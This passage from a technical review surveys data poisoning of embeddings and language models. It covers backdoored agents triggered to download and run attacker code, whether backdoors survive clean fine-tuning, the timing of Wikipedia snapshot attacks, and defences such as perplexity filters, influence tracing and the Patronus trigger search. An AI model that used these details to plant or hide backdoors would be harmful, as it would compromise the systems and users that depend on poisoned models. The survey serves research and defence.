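Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more serious behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out users' requests by running computer commands. An attack succeeded if the agent issued a command to download and run a program from the attacker's website.

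One trigger was a company's name in an ordinary folder path, which a user might type in a request. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The researchers let the agent try each request 32 times and counted a success if it issued the command at least once.

| Parameters | Company name in a folder path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
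| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that text alone can plant an error that carries over to a different task. As in the 2020 study, the attacker had no part in the later training, and the error changed what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

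The experiment used 100 million tokens of poisoned text, one thousandth of the 100 billion total and about 240 times the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish study's 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the amount to 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked in the largest model, the only one they tested this way, but on only 1.4% of requests. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to make a freshly trained model produce gibberish but not to make a finished agent carry out a complicated action.

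### Why some backdoors survive clean training

A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model on clean data might hope to erase anything harmful in it. The results differ widely.

| Study | What the attacker planted | Clean training afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | An agent's command, through pretraining text | Instructions, preferences and practice tasks | 92.7%, in at least one of 32 tries |
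| Wen and colleagues | Revealing hidden instructions, through fine-tuning data | Sorting news by topic | About 40% |
| Graf and colleagues | A brand preference, through pretraining text | Chat and safety examples | 2.6 points of 19.0 |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning* | Answering harmful requests, through fine-tuning data | Preferences between safe and harmful answers | No visible effect |
| Shen and colleagues | A fixed output, in a published model | 512,000 product reviews | No useful effect |

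The figure of about 40% comes from *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026). *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, reports the loss of the backdoor shown in the fourth row.

Part of the gap between 92.7% and 40% comes from how success is counted. An agent that issues the command in only 8% of its attempts has about a 93% chance of issuing it at least once in 32 attempts (1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93), so the per-attempt success rate behind the 92.7% could be as low as about 8%. Counting over many attempts makes sense for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, but the result is not comparable with a single-attempt rate.

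Clean training also seems to work best when it directly targets the planted behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning*, the backdoor made a model answer harmful requests, and the later training taught it to prefer safe answers to such requests. Hu and colleagues' clean training also included safety preferences, but these had nothing to do with folder paths, and that stage hardly changed the success rate, which went from 92.0% to 91.3%.

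Shen and colleagues saw something similar with single words. After fine-tuning on product reviews, the trigger "bad" had to appear about 15 times in a text to change the label, while "the" needed fewer than two appearances on average. "The" was far more common in the reviews, but "bad" helped distinguish good reviews from poor ones, so training probably changed how the model handled "bad". Fine-tuning can adjust a static embedding's vector for any word in the labelled sentences, but in these encoders a word's presence in those sentences did not seem to be enough to change how the model handled it.

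Large amounts of clean data can also weaken the attack. Most of Shen and colleagues' triggers began to weaken at about 128,000 reviews and were useless at 512,000. Most of the classification datasets they found on Hugging Face have fewer than 100,000 examples, so an ordinary developer would probably not have enough data to weaken the triggers.

Even models built the same way can differ. Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors for news topics and then trained new classifiers on BBC articles, the same kind of task. In BART, a backdoor for "Sci/Tech" still worked on 95% of texts with the trigger, but one for "Sports" worked on only 31%.

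Model size had no consistent effect either. Larger models kept more of the backdoor in the agent experiment but less of the brand preference. One possible explanation is that the clean data does not cover a rare link between a trigger and one exact command, while a mild preference between two brands is spread over many ordinary sentences and is easier to disturb. Neither study tested this explanation, and their largest models had only 4 billion and 1.3 billion parameters.

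Clean data can help the attacker if it is mixed into the same training run as the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers kept 600 poisoned examples fixed and added clean ones of the same kind. Two models showed the planted persona at most 8.3% of the time with up to 1,000 clean examples, but 72% and 77% of the time with 20,000. In a separate test with 200 poisoned examples, the persona almost never appeared when the clean data consisted of general instructions.

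## Detecting and limiting a poisoned embedding

Publishers and developers can catch planted text when they copy the source, clean the corpus, inspect the finished embedding, or test a system built on it. Researchers have tried only a few of the possible checks on poisoned text.

### Copying the source

Wikipedia does not allow programs to crawl its live site, so people who train models on it download a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopedia from a particular date. If a volunteer removes a bad edit an hour after the snapshot is taken, the snapshot still contains it.

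In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how far an attacker could exploit this. At the time, English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could predict fairly well when each article would be copied. They estimated from past edits that someone could have got bad edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of articles. The estimate doesn't account for bans or limits on how fast one person can edit, so it is probably too high for a single attacker. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one.

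One proposed remedy is to copy the articles into the snapshot in random order over a longer period. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to revert a bad edit. If the copying takes 24 hours and nobody knows when an article will be copied, an edit that lasts that long has about a 10% chance (2.5 / 24) of entering the snapshot. The other remedy is to hold the snapshot back and apply corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. About half of the recorded reversions came within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would cut the share that come too late from about 50% to 10%.

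These percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted. They leave out text that no volunteer ever notices, and waiting a day does not remove that text. Carlini and colleagues expect the remedies to work less well on articles with little activity and in languages with few moderators.

A day's delay matters little for an embedding that people may use for ten years. A publisher could also leave out all text less than, say, three months old, which would force an attacker to plan ahead and keep the text in place for that long. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* similarly uses the dates of training examples to measure how early an attack began and how long it lasted, whereas most earlier work counted only the poisoned examples. However, a long delay means that new words reach the embedding later, and new words are a main reason for retraining.

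Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in 2023. It has since changed its snapshots, but apparently for other reasons. In January 2026, it stopped making the mid-month snapshot and began to publish files from a new system that it describes as more stable, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. The plan for that system, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, also gives reliability as the aim. Neither entry mentions poisoning, a random order or a waiting period. Halving the number of snapshots gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but the attacker can still predict when a monthly one will be made.

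### Keeping a record of the data

Publishers of datasets that consist of web links can use a different safeguard, which is to attach a cryptographic hash to each link. A hash is a short code calculated from the original file, and an altered file produces a different one. Publishers of six of the ten image datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined added hashes after the researchers contacted them. Checking the hashes keeps out pictures swapped in by someone who bought an expired web domain, but it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes.

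For a Wikipedia snapshot, a hash only shows that everybody has the same copy, including any planted text.

A fuller record of where the data came from helps mainly after someone has discovered an attack. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency, other US agencies and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends a signed log of every change to a dataset that people can add to but not delete from. Even noting the version helps. Carlson and colleagues name the exact Wikipedia file behind their new GloVe vectors, dated 20 July 2024, whereas the developers of the 2014 vectors did not carefully document theirs. If someone found planted sentences in Wikipedia's edit history, users of the newer vectors could check whether the sentences were online on that date, but users of the older ones would have to guess whether their data included them.

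The guide also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. This is doubtful advice against the 2020 attack, which still worked when the victim mixed other web text into Wikipedia. If the poisoned word is made up, there are also no clean examples of it to add.

### Watching for unusual words

A publisher could count every word in each new corpus and investigate any sudden rise, but Schuster and colleagues argue that this would rarely expose their attack. In their résumé experiment, the attack raised the frequency of an established target word such as "iOS" by at most 13%, and usually by much less. The made-up word's count does jump from zero to several hundred, but so do the counts of genuine new words. The paper's example is "covfefe", a typing error in a 2017 tweet by Donald Trump that millions of people repeated within hours.

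The Wikipedia and newswire table that Carlson and colleagues trained in 2024 contains over 700,000 words that were not in the 2014 version, even after they excluded numbers and words with non-Latin letters. Checking these words by hand would take a reviewer nearly 1,000 hours at five seconds per word. Many genuine new words, such as "skibidi", "rizz" and "fyp", also look odd out of context.

Counting pairs of words would be more informative, because a made-up word that often appears beside "iOS" is more suspicious than one that is merely new. But genuine product names often appear there too. An attack can also work solely by placing the made-up word among words that appear near "iOS", so the suspicious pair may never occur.

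A minimum count takes less work, because a word that appears fewer times than the minimum receives no vector. Carlson and colleagues chose a minimum of 20 because, of the values they tried, it gave vectors that best matched the co-occurrence counts. They were not trying to stop attacks, and 20 is too low to do so, because the successful attacks in the résumé experiment used between 211 and 661 sequences on average, each containing the made-up word.

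A minimum word frequency high enough to stop such attacks would remove much of the vocabulary. In the 2020 study's Twitter corpus, a minimum of 250 occurrences would have left only about 50,000 words in a table with room for 400,000. The lost words would include most of the rare names that make a pretrained embedding useful.

### Filtering improbable sentences

The basic attack adds strings of words that do not form sentences, which suggests using a language model to find them. Such a model estimates the probability of each word from the words before it. Perplexity summarises these estimates for a whole sentence:

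perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

Here N is the number of words and p is the probability the model gave each one. If every word in a sentence has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If half the words have a probability of 1/10 and the other half 1/1,000, it is 100. A filter discards every sentence whose perplexity is above a chosen limit.

Schuster and colleagues tested this on tweets with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A limit that removed 80% of the added sequences also removed 20% of the real tweets. On their full corpus of 45 million tweets, it would remove 9 million. If an attacker added 600 sequences, the filter would catch 480 of them, but they would make up only about one in every 19,000 rejected sequences, too few to reveal the attack to someone reading through the rejected text.

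The remaining fifth may still be enough. Of 211 added sequences, about 42 would survive, which is above a minimum count of 20.

The researchers then tried a much stricter filter on a sample of 2 million tweets, discarding the half with the highest perplexity. This stopped the basic attack for most of the 20 target words. The average similarity between the made-up word and its target fell from 0.80 to 0.21. More than half of the made-up words appeared fewer than five times in the remaining text and so received no vector, which suggests that a filter and a minimum count work better together than either does alone. However, when the attacker made the added text look more natural, even discarding half the corpus did not reliably stop the attack.

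Filtering has other drawbacks. Running a language model over a whole corpus is slow, so the researchers used a sample. Tweets that are ungrammatical or use new slang probably have high perplexity too, so the filter may remove the text from which an embedding learns new words. The language model's training text also comes largely from the public web, where an attacker could try to poison it too.

### Comparing an embedding with its predecessor

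Once the embedding exists, a publisher can list the nearest neighbours of important words and compare them with those in the previous version. A meaningless string next to "iOS" would stand out, but a plausible product name would not.

Poisoning is hard to detect from changes in a word's neighbours, mainly because ordinary edits and random choices in training also change them. Training several embeddings on the same corpus would help to separate changes caused by the text from random ones. A new neighbour that appears in all of the embeddings must come from the text, while one that appears in only one is probably an accident. The publisher would still have to work out whether the text was an ordinary edit or an attack, and would have to pay for several training runs.

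### Tracing a vector back to documents

If a neighbour looks suspicious, the next step is to find the text that put it there. Removing a document and retraining the embedding shows that document's effect, but doing this for every document in a large corpus is not feasible. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan et al., 2018) describes a way to estimate the effect for GloVe without retraining.

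Their shortcut treats the context vectors and bias terms as fixed. Each word's vector then depends only on that word's own row of co-occurrence counts. The program subtracts one document's counts from the row and estimates the new vector:

new vector ≈ old vector − H⁻¹ × (slope without the document − slope with it)

Here, the slope is that of GloVe's error for this word, and H is a matrix that describes how quickly the slope changes. For a vocabulary of 400,000 words with 100 numbers each, the shortcut replaces an H of about 81 million rows and as many columns with a separate 100 by 100 matrix for each word.

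Brunet and colleagues used the method to study gender bias, measured by whether science words lie closer than arts words to male terms. They removed sets of articles that should raise or lower the bias, then retrained. The predicted changes in bias were very accurate, with a squared correlation of at least 0.985 in every test. In 20 years of *New York Times* articles, removing a selected 0.07% of the articles reversed the bias. On a small version of Wikipedia, the method's ten highest-ranked documents accounted for 40% of the bias, compared with 4% for ten chosen by a simpler method based on PMI.

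In their tests, rare words moved the most when documents were removed, as expected given how easy it is to place a new word. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related ones, so a search for those words would have missed them. A search for the targeted words might also miss an attack that works through shared neighbours.

The method adds little for a made-up word, because every sentence containing the word is suspect and an ordinary text search will find them all. It should be more useful for an established name. If a company's vector has drifted towards place names, the method could rank the documents most responsible for the drift. Attackers might spread their text over many documents, but an investigator can group text by author or date and remove a whole group.

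The tracing method assumes a small change, but the largest attack on company names could add as many as one sequence for every two original appearances of the name. Brunet and colleagues found that their estimates were too low when removing articles reversed the bias, but the estimates still ranked the sets of articles correctly, which matters most to an investigator. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) extends this tracing to other models, including word2vec, and again uses bias as an example.

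### Measuring how much text supports a vector

GloVe-V, Vallebueno and colleagues' method for estimating the uncertainty of each GloVe vector, relies on the same shortcut. A word has a small margin of error if it appears often, alongside many different words, and if its vector fits its co-occurrence counts well. A search engine could use this margin to ignore any neighbour in the embedding whose position is based on too little text.

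This would also exclude many genuine rare words, and it might not exclude a planted one. Vallebueno and colleagues can calculate a margin only for words with more distinct neighbours than the vector has numbers. An attack with 211 sequences has room for about 2,100 neighbours, so a made-up word could easily have more than 100 distinct ones. The margin measures how well the vector fits the counts, not whether the counts come from genuine text, so the vector may look quite reliable if the attacker's text is consistent.

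Vallebueno and colleagues compare GloVe-V with the document bootstrap, an older technique that might be better at detecting poisoning. It draws many random samples of documents, trains an embedding on each and measures how much the embeddings differ. The vector for a word that is common in only a few documents varies a great deal, because many samples leave those documents out. Text planted in a handful of articles would therefore produce an unstable neighbour, but text spread over hundreds of articles would not. The technique is also far too slow for a large corpus.

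Neither research team tried its method on a poisoned corpus. Comparing neighbours between versions is also untested on poisoned text, since the studies of changing neighbours described earlier all used ordinary text. These checks are promising for investigating a suspected poisoning, but nobody knows how often they would correctly flag one in the first place.

### Testing the names and queries that matter

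A developer who only downloads the embedding has less control over the corpus but knows which words matter. Poisoning hardly changed the name recognisers' average accuracy, so a useful test has to check individual words.

For search, a developer can quickly check the nearest neighbours of each target word. The résumé experiment had 18 target words, so checking five neighbours for each would mean reading 90 words, and a string that nobody recognises should be easy to spot. For translation, the developer can list every English word that the program translates as "café" and look for any that don't belong. For name recognition, a bank could put its own borrowers' names into a few dozen ordinary sentences and compare the labels before and after switching to a new embedding. These tests cover only the words on the list, and a new name that sounds real may go unnoticed.

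The NSA guide's rule of thumb is that a gradual change in performance suggests a model is ageing, while an abrupt change suggests an attack. A single poisoned word would cause neither change in overall performance, so the rule is more useful if the developer applies it to performance on each name separately.

Some design changes would limit the damage even if nobody notices the attack. In the résumé experiment, each made-up string appeared in only one résumé, so a search engine that added a neighbour to a query only if it occurred in at least five of the engine's own documents would have ignored them all. This rule would also exclude some rare but genuine technical terms, and a group of applicants could evade it by agreeing on one string. Giving added words less weight than the original query would also help. Schuster and colleagues tested neither change.

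A developer can also compare two embeddings trained on different sources and accept a neighbour only if it appears in both. An attacker would then have to poison both sources. This check works badly for new words, which may not have reached the second source yet. Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar rule for captioned pictures from the web, where a caption is trusted only if many sites use it.

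A name recognition model can rely partly on spelling and context instead of the embedding, but in the 2020 experiments this helped only against attacks that hid a company, not against those that promoted an invented one.

### Searching a pretrained model for triggers

Contextual encoders need different tests because a backdoor can be in their layers while the table of word vectors looks normal. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches a downloaded model for the words that trigger a backdoor. The tool is meant for models that an attacker tampered with before publication, including those made with Shen and colleagues' method.

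In a backdoored BERT, different texts with the trigger had nearly identical vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.65 in a clean model. The same text with and without the trigger had a similarity of only 0.08, compared with 0.97. Patronus looks for words that cause this pattern:

1. It inserts several random words into clean texts and records the model's output.
2. It estimates which replacement words would make the pattern stronger, swaps them in and repeats the process.
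3. It flags a word if texts with and without it have a similarity below 0.4, and different texts with it have a similarity above 0.9.

The developer can then block inputs that contain the flagged words, or repair the model by training it on ordinary examples with those words added and the correct labels kept. This teaches the model to ignore the words.

Patronus found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 15 clean ones, though that small sample is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 18%. In its most thorough setting, the tool found nearly all triggers that the model keeps as a single piece of text, but only 77% to 86% of those the model splits into several. About half of the flagged words were not triggers the attacker had planted.

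The repair still worked well. The table shows how often, as a percentage, a BERT model gave the attacker's label to texts with a trigger. Clean models also sometimes give that label by mistake.

| Task | Clean model | Backdoored model | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.0 | 100.0 | 7.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 30.9 | 100.0 | 29.9 |
| Spam emails | 0.4 | 58.6 | 0.7 |
| News topics | 5.6 | 78.0 | 3.6 |

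Accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall in any of the four tasks. Zhao and colleagues also designed attacks to evade their own search, and the repair still worked against the strongest of them. The tool can also clean a model before anyone trains it for a task, but the published results of that kind of repair for this backdoor evidently contain a copying error, with the figures for four tasks repeated under four others.

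The most thorough search took about an hour per model. Developers need full access to the model's parameters and some clean text to run the test, so they cannot use it on a model that is available only as an online service.

Patronus covers a narrower problem than its success rates may suggest. To find triggers made of several pieces, it searches a list of 7,000 words, which is unlikely to include a new company name. Zhao and colleagues tested it mostly on encoders, plus one language model of 1.3 billion parameters. They used only tasks that sort texts into categories and did not test shifted word meanings. A model that has learned from planted comments to prefer one brand has no trigger to find, and its outputs for different texts need not look alike. The same is true of a GloVe table in which "brellin" lies next to "coffee", since the vector for "brellin" looks like that of any other drink.
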